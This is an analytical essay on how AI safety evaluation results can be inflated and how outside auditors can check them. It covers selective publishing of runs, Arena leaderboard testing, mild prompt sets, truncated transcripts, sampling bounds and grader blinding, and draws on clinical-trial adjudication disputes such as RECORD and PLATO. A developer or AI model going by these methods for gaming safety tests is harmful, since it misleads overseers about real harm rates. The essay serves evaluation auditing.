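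*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about the same practice in experiments with people, such as when a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results. Publishing all ten runs would fix the problem and also give a better estimate, since their 2,000 combined results are enough to measure the 5% rate to within about one point.

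### The Leaderboard Illusion

A well-documented case of this in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by quality. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model there and could publish only the best result.

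The researchers collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. This turned up 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that can read images brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

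They also proved that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a typical one, the reverse of the lowest-of-ten effect. They then tested this on the site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It also calculated that testing 50 versions would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually remove this gain.

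LMArena fairly objected to the size of the effect. The paper's largest figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the scores would vary. The figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies criticised in the paper, though they disclosed this.

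The overlapping margins of error are a much weaker defence. Only noise can make the scores of two identical copies differ, and a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena also didn't dispute the count of 27 private versions.

Arena's best argument was that new votes correct a lucky score, but this only works for a live leaderboard. A harm rate in a launch report gets no new results, so a lucky one stays as it is. Arena (2026) still lets companies test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw. But it now marks a score from such tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, and it won't stop testing a public model once it has started. Safety evaluators could similarly repeat the test after release and commit to publishing the result.

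Llama 4 also shows why it matters which version of a model a developer tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer could similarly run a safety test on an unusually cautious version of its model without faking any transcripts.

### Gentle prompts

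A developer that submits every run and never repeats a test can still lower the harm rate by choosing milder prompts. Suppose its model gives harmful replies to 1% of mild prompts and 21% of hard ones. A test with 800 mild prompts and 200 hard ones would yield about 50 harmful transcripts, a harm rate of 5%. A test with 950 mild prompts and 50 hard ones would yield about 20, a rate of 2%.

Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate in real use, unless there is reason to think those prompts resemble real queries. She compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly intentional, because the collections imitate attackers and most real users are not attackers. As far as Kaur knows, nobody has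 published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

An evaluator can check whether a test is too gentle by trying it on a model known to be unsafe. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptably safe one. If the attacks then fail against a new model, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. But if the attacks succeed against the safe model 85% of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which is weak evidence that the new model is safe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build deliberately unsafe models for comparison but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

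### Cutting out the harmful part

The harmful part of a reply may also never reach the grader. *SafeStart* disclosed that it cut replies to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one judge and 512 for another, which is routine. If a reply begins with warnings and background and gives dangerous instructions only after the 1,100th token, even a perfect grader would correctly label the shortened version harmless. Beyer and colleagues note that reply length affects measured harm rates and that researchers have no common standard for it. They recommend grading the complete reply, since that is what a user would read.

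The bound for withheld runs also applies to shortened transcripts. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts are incomplete and labeled "not harmful", the true harm rate could be up to 10 percentage points higher than reported. An outsider with the original files can remove this uncertainty by reading them in full. If the developer edited the originals too, the outsider would need a copy or a digital fingerprint from before the edit.

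### What a random sample can recover

An outsider doesn't have to read every transcript to find problems like these. Suppose a share p of the runs in a register has some fault, such as harmful behaviour in text that the grader never saw. A single random draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching it at least once is

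1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of runs have a fault, an outsider who draws 299 transcripts at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^299) of finding at least one faulty run. The size of the register hardly matters unless it is small, in which case the chance is slightly higher because the outsider won't draw the same transcript twice. In a register of 1,000 runs with 10 faulty ones, 299 draws would include at least one faulty run about 97% of the time.

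| Share of runs with the fault | Draws needed for a 95% chance of catching it | Chance that 299 draws catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

Sampling therefore finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers models that give an unsafe reply about once in a million tries. An evaluator who tried a prompt ten times on such a model would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe reply, and would need about three million tries for a 95% chance.

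If the outsider finds no faults, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common they are. The limit is the value of p at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logs gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a random sample of 300 runs is clean, the outsider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the runs in the register are faulty.

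Drug researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, aimed for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 but tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent question for an AI audit is whether the outsider could see the whole transcript.

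Kaur wants developers to report such limits instead of just saying that they saw no harmful outputs. For AdvBench, a collection of 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs would support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.57%. This limit assumes that the prompts are independent, but many collections contain many variations on the same few requests. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as about 150 independent prompts. An outsider who draws at random from a register can ignore this correlation when estimating the harm rate for that register, but not when predicting how the model will handle new prompts.

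### Why the sample must cover every run and both labels

The outsider has to sample from the full register, because a random sample of submitted transcripts contains no information about the withheld ones. Suppose a developer submits 900 of 1,000 transcripts, and the outsider reads a random 300 of the 900 and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the harm rate among the submitted runs is about 1%, which is 0.9% of the whole test. The other 100 runs could all be harmful, which adds 10% and raises the limit for the whole test to about 10.9%. If the outsider had drawn the same clean sample from all 1,000 runs, the limit would be about 1%.

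*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If 99% of residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, that is good evidence that burglary is rare, but the same result is not good evidence if only 10% answer.

The sample must also include transcripts that the grader labelled "not harmful". A developer might offer an outsider only the flagged transcripts, since there are few of them and they seem the most important. But rereading those can only reveal false alarms, so it can lower the harm rate and never raise it. Harm that the grader missed, or that was cut from the text it received, will be among the transcripts labelled "not harmful".

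Suppose a register lists 1,000 runs, of which the developer's grader flagged 20. An outsider reads all 20 flagged transcripts in full and agrees that they are harmful. The outsider then reads a random 300 of the 980 that passed and finds that 9 are harmful. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 29 missed cases among the 980 and an overall harm rate of about 4.9%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If the outsider had reread only the flagged transcripts, the audit would have confirmed the developer's rate of 2%.

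## Blinded and unblinded assessors compared in clinical trials

An outsider who regrades a random sample of transcripts can still be biased if they know whose model they are grading and what depends on the result. Medical researchers have measured this bias, because a doctor who judges whether a patient has recovered often knows which treatment the patient had and hopes it worked. Their best evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients.

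### How endpoint adjudication works

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial counts, such as a stroke or a death. Doctors at different hospitals may apply the definition of a stroke differently, so many large trials send suspected events to a central committee of specialists who don't know which treatment each patient received. Drug regulators in the US and Europe recommend this process, called adjudication.

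*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how adjudication worked in POINT, a trial of the drug clopidogrel in 4,881 people who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke. A doctor at the hospital first reported a suspected event on a standard form. The hospital then assembled a case file with a checklist, a short account of what happened, and redacted copies of discharge summaries, scan reports and laboratory results. In a trial where the hospital knows which treatment the patient received, someone also has to remove any sign of it from the file.

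Software then picked two committee members at random from the right specialty, and each classified the event separately, using the trial's written definitions. If they disagreed, a third member classified it too. If the third disagreed with both, the chair decided.

A committee that receives only the events hospitals report can't find events the hospitals missed. ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes, therefore searched all its records of serious events and follow-up visits for possible endpoints and sent those to the committee too.

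Blinding the committee is also not enough if the person who prepares the case file knows the treatment. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, give the example of a researcher who overstates or understates parts of a side effect when summarising it for the committee. They set two conditions for an unbiased verdict: the assessor must not know the treatment, and knowledge of the treatment must not have influenced the evidence. (The disputes over two drug trials, RECORD and PLATO, were about who handled the evidence.)

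### Two assessors for the same patient

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) pooled 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor separately judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated an odds ratio from each assessor's judgements. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group with the odds in the control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

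On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which the researchers describe as a 36% exaggeration. If blinded assessments gave an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessments would typically give about 0.51.

The same group reviewed trials that scored outcomes on a scale in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) and trials that measured the time until an event in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014).

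| Type of outcome | Trials behind the estimate | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 36% (odds ratio) |
| Score on a scale | 16, of 24 found | 68% (effect size), or 0.23 standard deviations |
| Time until an event | 7, of 18 found | 27% (hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur) |

These averages are imprecise. The interval for the 68% figure runs from 14% to 230%. The 27% figure leaves out four trials that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the usual intravenous form. The unblinded assessors in those trials favoured the intravenous form, which was the control. Pooling all eleven usable trials gives an exaggeration of 12%, which could have been due to chance. Assessors' bias seems to follow their expectations, so an outside grader who distrusts a developer could also be biased towards "harmful" verdicts.

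In a typical trial with a yes-or-no outcome, changing the unblinded verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, changing it for two of the 140 patients would have been enough. High agreement between assessors can therefore hide this kind of bias too, if most of the disagreements are in the same direction.

The unblinded assessors also recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. In total, they recorded 984 failures, compared with 1,335 for the blinded assessors.

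Most of these were small trials of surgery or other procedures, with outcomes that required judgement. The bias varied widely between trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor.

### Trials with adjudication committees

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) seems to contradict these findings. It covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients, in which hospital investigators and an adjudication committee classified the same events. On average, the investigators' odds ratios were the same as the committees' (a ratio of 1.00, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.04).

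ADVANCE is a well-documented example. Hata, Arima and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*, report how many patients had each event according to the hospitals, and what the committee did with those reports:

| Event | Reported by hospitals | Confirmed by committee | Added by committee | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any main endpoint | 2,443 | 2,077 | 48 | 2,125 |
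| Non-fatal stroke | 576 | 419 | 4 | 423 |
| Death from heart or artery disease | 487 | 447 | 95 | 542 |

The committee rejected 15% of the reported main endpoints, but the measured benefits hardly changed. Blood pressure treatment cut the risk of a main endpoint by 8% according to the hospitals and 9% according to the committee. For intensive blood sugar control, the figures were 8% and 10%. Adjudication probably cost more than a million dollars.

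Doctors in the blood-pressure comparison didn't know who was getting the real drug, but those in the blood-sugar comparison did. Hata and colleagues suggest that clear definitions and experienced doctors limited errors. They also point to PURSUIT, a trial in patients with acute heart problems, in whom heart attacks are harder to diagnose. There, the committee's verdicts did substantially change the estimated benefit.

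In the POINT trial, the hospitals didn't know which treatment each patient received. They and the committee agreed on 91% of main endpoints. The hazard ratio was 0.76 using the hospitals' verdicts and 0.75 using the committee's.

MR CLEAN tested a procedure for reopening blocked brain arteries in 500 stroke patients, who knew whether they had received it. One nurse phoned every patient after 90 days and scored their disability. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) report in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* that a blinded committee changed 53 of the nurse's scores, or 10.6%. The odds ratio for a better recovery was 1.60 using the nurse's scores and 1.67 using the committee's.

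This was a weak test of blinding, though. Nobody told the nurse which patients had received the procedure, but patients could have mentioned it, and the trial didn't check whether they had. The committee also had only the nurse's written reports of the calls. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a later stroke trial in which central reviewers used video or audio recordings and disagreed with 25.8% of the local scores. The fuller evidence may explain some of the difference from MR CLEAN, but the later trial also ran in nine countries, while MR CLEAN had a single interviewer. The later trial's treatment effects were similar whichever scores the researchers used.

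The STOP GAP trial compared two drugs for a painful skin ulcer. Clinicians who knew the treatment estimated each ulcer's area from its length and width, and blinded assessors traced its outline on photographs. *Investigating the effect of independent, blinded digital image assessment* (Patsko, Godolphin and colleagues, 2017) found that the clinicians overestimated the area, by an average of about 6 square centimetres at the start of the trial. Because they overestimated it for both drugs, the estimated difference in healing speed was the same with either method. The comparison makes the two methods look somewhat more alike than they were, because the trial used the clinicians' measurements for the 22 of 108 patients who lacked usable photographs.

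### Why the reviews disagree

In 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials, the hospital investigators didn't know which treatment each patient had received either, so a blinded committee had no bias from that knowledge to correct. The ratio for those trials was 1.00.

The investigators in the other 12 trials knew the treatment. In ten of these, the committee judged events that the investigators had identified. The ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), which gives no sign that the investigators exaggerated the benefit, but these committees couldn't find events that the investigators had left out. In the last two trials, the committee judged events found independently of the investigators, and the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), an exaggeration of 24%. Two trials are too few to settle the matter, but their arrangement is the closest to the one Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied. They had excluded trials with committees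 because a committee often knows the unblinded verdict or sees only the reported events.

The kind of error matters as well. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, distinguish non-differential misclassification, which is unrelated to treatment, from differential misclassification, which affects one group more than the other. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 80 and 100 of them have a stroke:

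| Assessors' errors | Strokes counted, drug | Strokes counted, placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Miss 20% of strokes in both groups (non-differential) | 64 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Wrongly count 5% of stroke-free patients in both groups (non-differential) | 126 | 145 | 0.87 |
| Miss 20% of strokes in the drug group only (differential) | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

Missing the same share of strokes in both groups leaves the relative risk unchanged. False alarms at the same rate in both groups make the drug look less effective than it is. The error that differs between the groups makes the drug look much more effective than it is, although it involves only 16 wrong verdicts, compared with 36 and 91 in the other two cases.

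Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations, using data from real stroke trials, in which differential errors in about 2% to 6% of patients were enough to change a trial's result. In a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, non-differential errors had to affect 65% of events to change the result. The researchers note that nobody has yet found a real stroke trial whose conclusions changed because of biased assessors.

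Other reviews have mixed results, partly because many compare separate trials, which can differ in much more than blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 from four studies of that kind, which combined objective and subjective outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) when they pooled only comparisons within the same trial, across 83 trials. This is more convincing evidence of bias because both assessors judged the same outcomes, but the effect is much smaller than 36%.

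According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, local doctors slightly overstated how well drugs delayed tumour growth, but not how often tumours shrank. Only about half of the reports that mentioned both local and central assessments gave both results.

### What carries over to harm labels

The reassuring results from Cochrane and ADVANCE compare two groups of patients. A harm rate usually describes one model, so there is no control group to cancel out the same errors. In ADVANCE, the committee barely changed the treatment effects, but it lowered the share of patients with a main endpoint from 21.9% to 19.1%. If the trial had needed a share below 20%, the choice of assessor would have decided the result. The errors also went in both directions, with the hospitals counting 36% more non-fatal strokes and 10% fewer deaths from heart or artery disease than the committee.

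When a developer compares two models, the grader's errors can cancel, but only if the grader is equally accurate on both. Fiedler's exam judges were not equally accurate in their comparisons. Knowing which model is new could widen the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 10%, and a grader favours the new one as much as Hróbjartsson's unblinded assessors favoured the treated patients. The grader would report 6.5% for the new model and 8.2% for the old one. Both rates would be too low, and the new model would seem about a fifth less harmful than the old one despite being equally harmful.

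Blinding should be much easier for transcripts than for patients, since software can delete a model's name. The style of a transcript may still reveal the model, for example through a familiar way of refusing or of laying out an answer. X-rays can similarly reveal a patient's treatment in clinical trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed a ceramic material used only in the experimental treatment. They also cite a study in which digitally altering X-rays of broken hips hid the type of implant without making surgeons' ratings less reliable. An evaluator could rewrite every transcript in a uniform style, but the rewriting might remove or soften the harmful part.

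A simpler precaution is to check whether the blinding worked. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient had. If the blinding worked and the trial has two equal groups, about half the guesses should be right. An evaluator could also ask graders to guess which model produced each transcript, although this wouldn't show whether hiding a model's identity removes a grader's bias.

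Blinding the grader also doesn't correct bias in the evidence itself, such as trimmed or selected transcripts. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared trials of similar drugs and doses. When patients knew which treatment they were taking, the odds ratios for side effects were about a third lower than in blinded trials. The results were almost the same when doctors knew the treatment. Across 858 trials, whether the outcome assessors knew made no difference on average, possibly because assessors depend on what patients and doctors choose to report. Because the study compared separate trials, other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

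When blinding isn't possible, researchers can choose an outcome that requires less judgement. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of blood transfusions in which everyone at a hospital knew the treatment. The researchers counted further bleeding only if an internal examination, a scan or surgery confirmed it, and ignored less certain signs such as vomiting blood. Judgements about cause are much less reliable. In ENOS, a stroke trial that Godolphin and colleagues discuss, hospitals and adjudicators agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious side effect.

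A harm rubric can likewise be based on whether an agent deleted a file, which the computer's records can confirm, rather than on whether it behaved recklessly. But a strict definition misses some cases. The transfusion trial may have missed bleeding in patients who were too ill for the examination, and an agent that tried to delete files and failed would pass a rubric that counts only deleted files.

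## Two drug trials disputed over who handled the evidence

Blinded committees decided which patients had suffered a heart attack or stroke in RECORD, a trial of a diabetes drug, and in PLATO, a trial of a heart drug. Their decisions did not settle the disputes over the trials, because critics questioned the evidence the committees had received. An outside team later regraded RECORD's events from the original records, but PLATO has had no such review.

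### RECORD and the Duke re-evaluation

In 2007 an analysis of earlier studies, co-written by the cardiologist Steven Nissen, linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) to heart attacks. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was already running a trial called RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients between 2001 and 2008. Half took rosiglitazone with another diabetes drug, and half took two older drugs. The trial was open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking which drugs. Doctors at the hospitals reported deaths and hospital stays, a contractor prepared blinded case files, and a committee judged the cases.

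The trial found no overall increase in heart problems. But in 2010, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that it had recorded too few events, perhaps because hospitals or the contractor had mishandled some. The FDA severely restricted the drug and told GSK to commission a re-evaluation. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group that runs trials, did the work.

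*Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes how Duke looked for events that the original committee had not seen. Software scanned GSK's database for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, including side-effect reports that no hospital had submitted as an endpoint. Coordinators then read the paper forms separately. A physician also rechecked a random 5% of the patients whose forms had raised no suspicion, as an auditor might reread transcripts labelled "not harmful". The search found 2,911 suspected events. Duke dropped 701 as duplicates or false leads and sent the other 2,210 to its reviewers.

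GSK did the first round of blinding, removing patients' identities, their assigned treatment and their other diabetes drugs from the files before Duke's staff saw them. Duke's coordinators then checked each file and removed any remaining clues. Two physicians judged each event separately, and a committee of at least three settled disagreements. Nobody from GSK or the original committee took part in these verdicts, and Duke kept the treatment codes from its clinical team until all verdicts were final.

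Duke also asked hospitals for missing documents, with little success. The hospitals did not answer 74 of its 197 queries about particular events, replied to 81 that there was nothing more, and gave new information in response to 42. Many of their research teams had disbanded by then.

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compared Duke's verdicts with the original ones. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher event rate with rosiglitazone.

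| Event | Original committee: rosiglitazone v older drugs | Hazard ratio | Duke: rosiglitazone v older drugs | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 | 181 v 188 | 0.95 |
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 | 68 v 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 | 50 v 63 | 0.79 |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 | 139 v 160 | 0.86 |

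The two groups of reviewers disagreed about the cause of death in 52 of 251 cases (21%). Duke's physicians more often called a poorly documented death "unknown", and the trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. This added 28 deaths to the cardiovascular count in the rosiglitazone group and 25 in the other, so the comparison hardly changed.

Duke counted 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not, five in the rosiglitazone group and six in the comparison group. If someone had protected the drug by not reporting heart attacks recorded in the database, most of the 11 should have been in the rosiglitazone group. The near-even split is good evidence that GSK and its contractor processed the recorded events fairly.

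It also helps with a puzzle that Serebruany and Atar (2012) raised in *Central adjudication of myocardial infarction in outcome-driven clinical trials*. Hospitals had reported 24 more heart attacks with rosiglitazone than with the older drugs, and the original committee's verdicts cut that gap to eight. Duke's physicians also found a gap of eight, which suggests that the original committee's rejections were reasonable, at least given the documents available.

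### What Duke could not check

Nissen told the journalist Larry Husten that "Duke could only adjudicate what was provided to them by GSK" (Husten, 2013, *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*). He added that GSK was facing court cases and so had a strong incentive to supply the files in a way that favoured the drug.

According to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013), Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, said that GSK had given FDA reviewers incomplete data and might have done the same to Duke. He thought the FDA, not GSK, should have sent Duke the data. He also argued that the re-evaluation wasn't truly independent. GSK paid for it, and the chairs of RECORD's steering committee and original endpoint committee co-authored the published results. Mahaffey disclosed that he had received research grants and consulting fees from GSK.

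Most of the FDA's reviewers disagreed with Marciniak. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports that one of them, Preston Dunnmon, called Duke's work "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive". He saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results, intentionally or otherwise. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013), three senior officials wrote that Marciniak was treating everyone involved as unreliable because of their contracts or flaws in unrelated work. The officials found the data on deaths reassuring.

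Marciniak's earlier review of RECORD also had a blinding problem. According to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013), another FDA medical officer, Karen Murry Mahoney, noted that he had presented the review as blinded when its case reviews were not. He had apparently redacted the files himself and then judged them.

Dunnmon and Nissen could both be right, since Duke may have judged the records fairly even if the records were incomplete. Nissen offered a motive for withholding evidence but no example of a withheld file. The FDA reviewers could not detect a heart attack that a hospital never recorded. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many events went unreported, and that they couldn't correct for biases caused by the open-label design. Their follow-up for heart attacks and strokes was incomplete for about 740 patients, twice the number who had an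 endpoint. A worst-case bound like the one for withheld runs would therefore allow either a large benefit or a large harm.

In June 2013, 19 of the 26 members of an FDA panel voted to ease or lift the restrictions on rosiglitazone, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). All of them said they couldn't completely rule out a risk. The FDA later replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers.

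### PLATO's heart attacks before and after adjudication

PLATO compared AstraZeneca's drug ticagrelor (Brilinta), which helps prevent blood clots, with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients in 43 countries. Unlike RECORD, it hid the treatment from patients and doctors. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died from vascular causes (hazard ratio 0.84). A blinded 51-member committee reviewed more than 10,000 suspected events. One of its two chairs was Kenneth Mahaffey, who later led Duke's re-evaluation of RECORD.

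The trial's most persistent critic is Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher at Johns Hopkins University and co-author of the 2012 paper on adjudication. He filed a whistleblower lawsuit against AstraZeneca in September 2012, accusing it of submitting false data to the US government. His complaint said that the committee had added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. Doshi (2024), in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, confirmed those figures from FDA records. The trial investigators' own paper, *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, gives a second set of counts:

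| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA records: reported by hospitals | 504 | 548 | 44 |
| FDA records: after adjudication | 504 | 593 | 89 |
| Investigators' paper: reported by hospitals | 580 | 618 | 38 |
| Investigators' paper: after adjudication | 610 | 689 | 79 |

The two sets of numbers are compatible. According to the investigators' paper, 504 and 593 are the heart attacks that counted towards the main endpoint. The larger numbers probably include silent heart attacks and repeat ones in the same patient, which the protocol excluded. In this fuller count, adjudication added 30 heart attacks to the ticagrelor group and 71 to the clopidogrel group. Serebruany's "zero" is true only of the narrower count, and is a net figure even there, since the committee could have added some heart attacks and rejected just as many. Adjudication roughly doubled the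 gap between the groups by either count.

The imbalance could be partly innocent, because the committee also reviewed patients whose blood tests suggested a heart attack and so was bound to find some that hospitals had missed. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, more of the missed ones would be in the clopidogrel group. But at a hazard ratio of 0.84, about 46 of the 101 extra heart attacks should have been in the ticagrelor group, but only 30 were.

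The hazard ratio for all heart attacks changed much less than the gap did, from 0.88 (95% interval 0.78 to 1.00) to 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95), but the change made the result statistically significant. The main endpoint also became significant. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, cite FDA reviews in which the hospitals' verdicts gave a hazard ratio of 0.92 for that endpoint, which was not significant (p = 0.095).

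### The committee's decisions

Serebruany and colleagues, who include Marciniak, sued for the committee's records in 2021 and obtained a redacted list of its decisions. Across all 10,704 decisions, disagreements with the hospitals were fairly balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. But the committee overruled the hospital on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, and 139 of those decisions favoured ticagrelor.

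The paper puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 485 trillion, which is far too low. If each of the 211 decisions were a coin flip, the chance of 139 or more favouring ticagrelor would be about 1 in 400,000. If the drug works, a coin flip is also the wrong comparison, for the reason given above. The analysis also seems to leave out events that the committee rejected, and some of its printed confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding estimates.

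Serebruany also has financial interests here. His company paid for the study, and he received compensation for a patent application involving prasugrel, a competing drug. The paper admits that it has no proof that the committee knew who was taking which drug. It suggests that the committee may instead have received thorough files on clopidogrel patients and incomplete ones on ticagrelor patients.

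Doshi found a similar imbalance among 20 deaths over which the committee had a major disagreement that it never resolved. Seventeen of these patients were taking clopidogrel, compared with the 11 or so one would expect given that more clopidogrel patients died overall. In six cases, the final verdict reversed the hospital's view on whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, each time in ticagrelor's favour. Doshi thinks the imbalance raises the possibility of unblinding. He may be right, but six deaths could not have produced the gap of 150 events in the main endpoint.

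Some of his other findings concern records that were wrong or incomplete regardless of what the committee decided. An investigator at one site in South East Asia was almost certain that none of its patients had died, but the FDA's data listed four deaths there. A Canadian doctor described a death as "clearly a vascular death", but AstraZeneca's database recorded that the hospital had attributed it to cancer. The main publication also left out 45 deaths that the company had discovered after patients withdrew their consent. The journal didn't dispute the omission but doubted that a correction would have any impact after 15 years.

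### Who monitored the hospitals

Monitors check that the data a hospital submits match its records. AstraZeneca monitored most of the trial itself, but outside contractors monitored all the sites in the US, Russia, Israel and Georgia. These four countries supplied 3,246 patients, or 17% of the total, and ticagrelor fared worse there. In the US, the hazard ratio was 1.27, compared with 0.81 elsewhere. An FDA medical review put the odds ratio for the US, Russia and Georgia combined at 1.21 (0.91 to 1.59), so the apparent harm in those countries could be due to chance. Doshi reports a dramatic benefit in Poland and Hungary, where AstraZeneca monitored the sites.

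The trial's leaders, Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, replied that there was "no reason to suspect an influence of monitoring organisation", and cited an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians". Doshi found that the lead statistician, Kevin Carroll, had worked at AstraZeneca for more than 20 years and had been its chief statistician, which the paper didn't disclose. The paper also didn't compare the main endpoint at company-monitored and contractor-monitored sites. Carroll told Doshi that such a comparison "makes absolutely no sense". He also said that he had disposed of all his financial interests in the company before submitting the paper.

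The comparison would have been worth publishing, but it couldn't have settled much, because both the choice of monitor and local medical care varied by country across these four countries. To separate their effects, AstraZeneca would have had to assign monitors at random to hospitals within the same country.

AstraZeneca attributed the US result to aspirin, which American doctors had prescribed in much higher doses. FDA scientists initially doubted this, and the agency asked for a more detailed analysis instead of approving the drug. Marciniak reviewed the new application and recommended against approval, calling it the least complete he had seen. According to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Multiple Aspirin Dose Analyses Reassured FDA On Brilinta's U.S. Efficacy*, the consistency of many analyses helped persuade the agency, which approved ticagrelor in 2011. The label in the FDA's *Approval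 Package* (2015) warns that taking more than 100 mg of aspirin a day makes the drug less effective. Still, the company proposed the aspirin explanation after seeing the results, and no trial had tested it when the FDA approved the drug.

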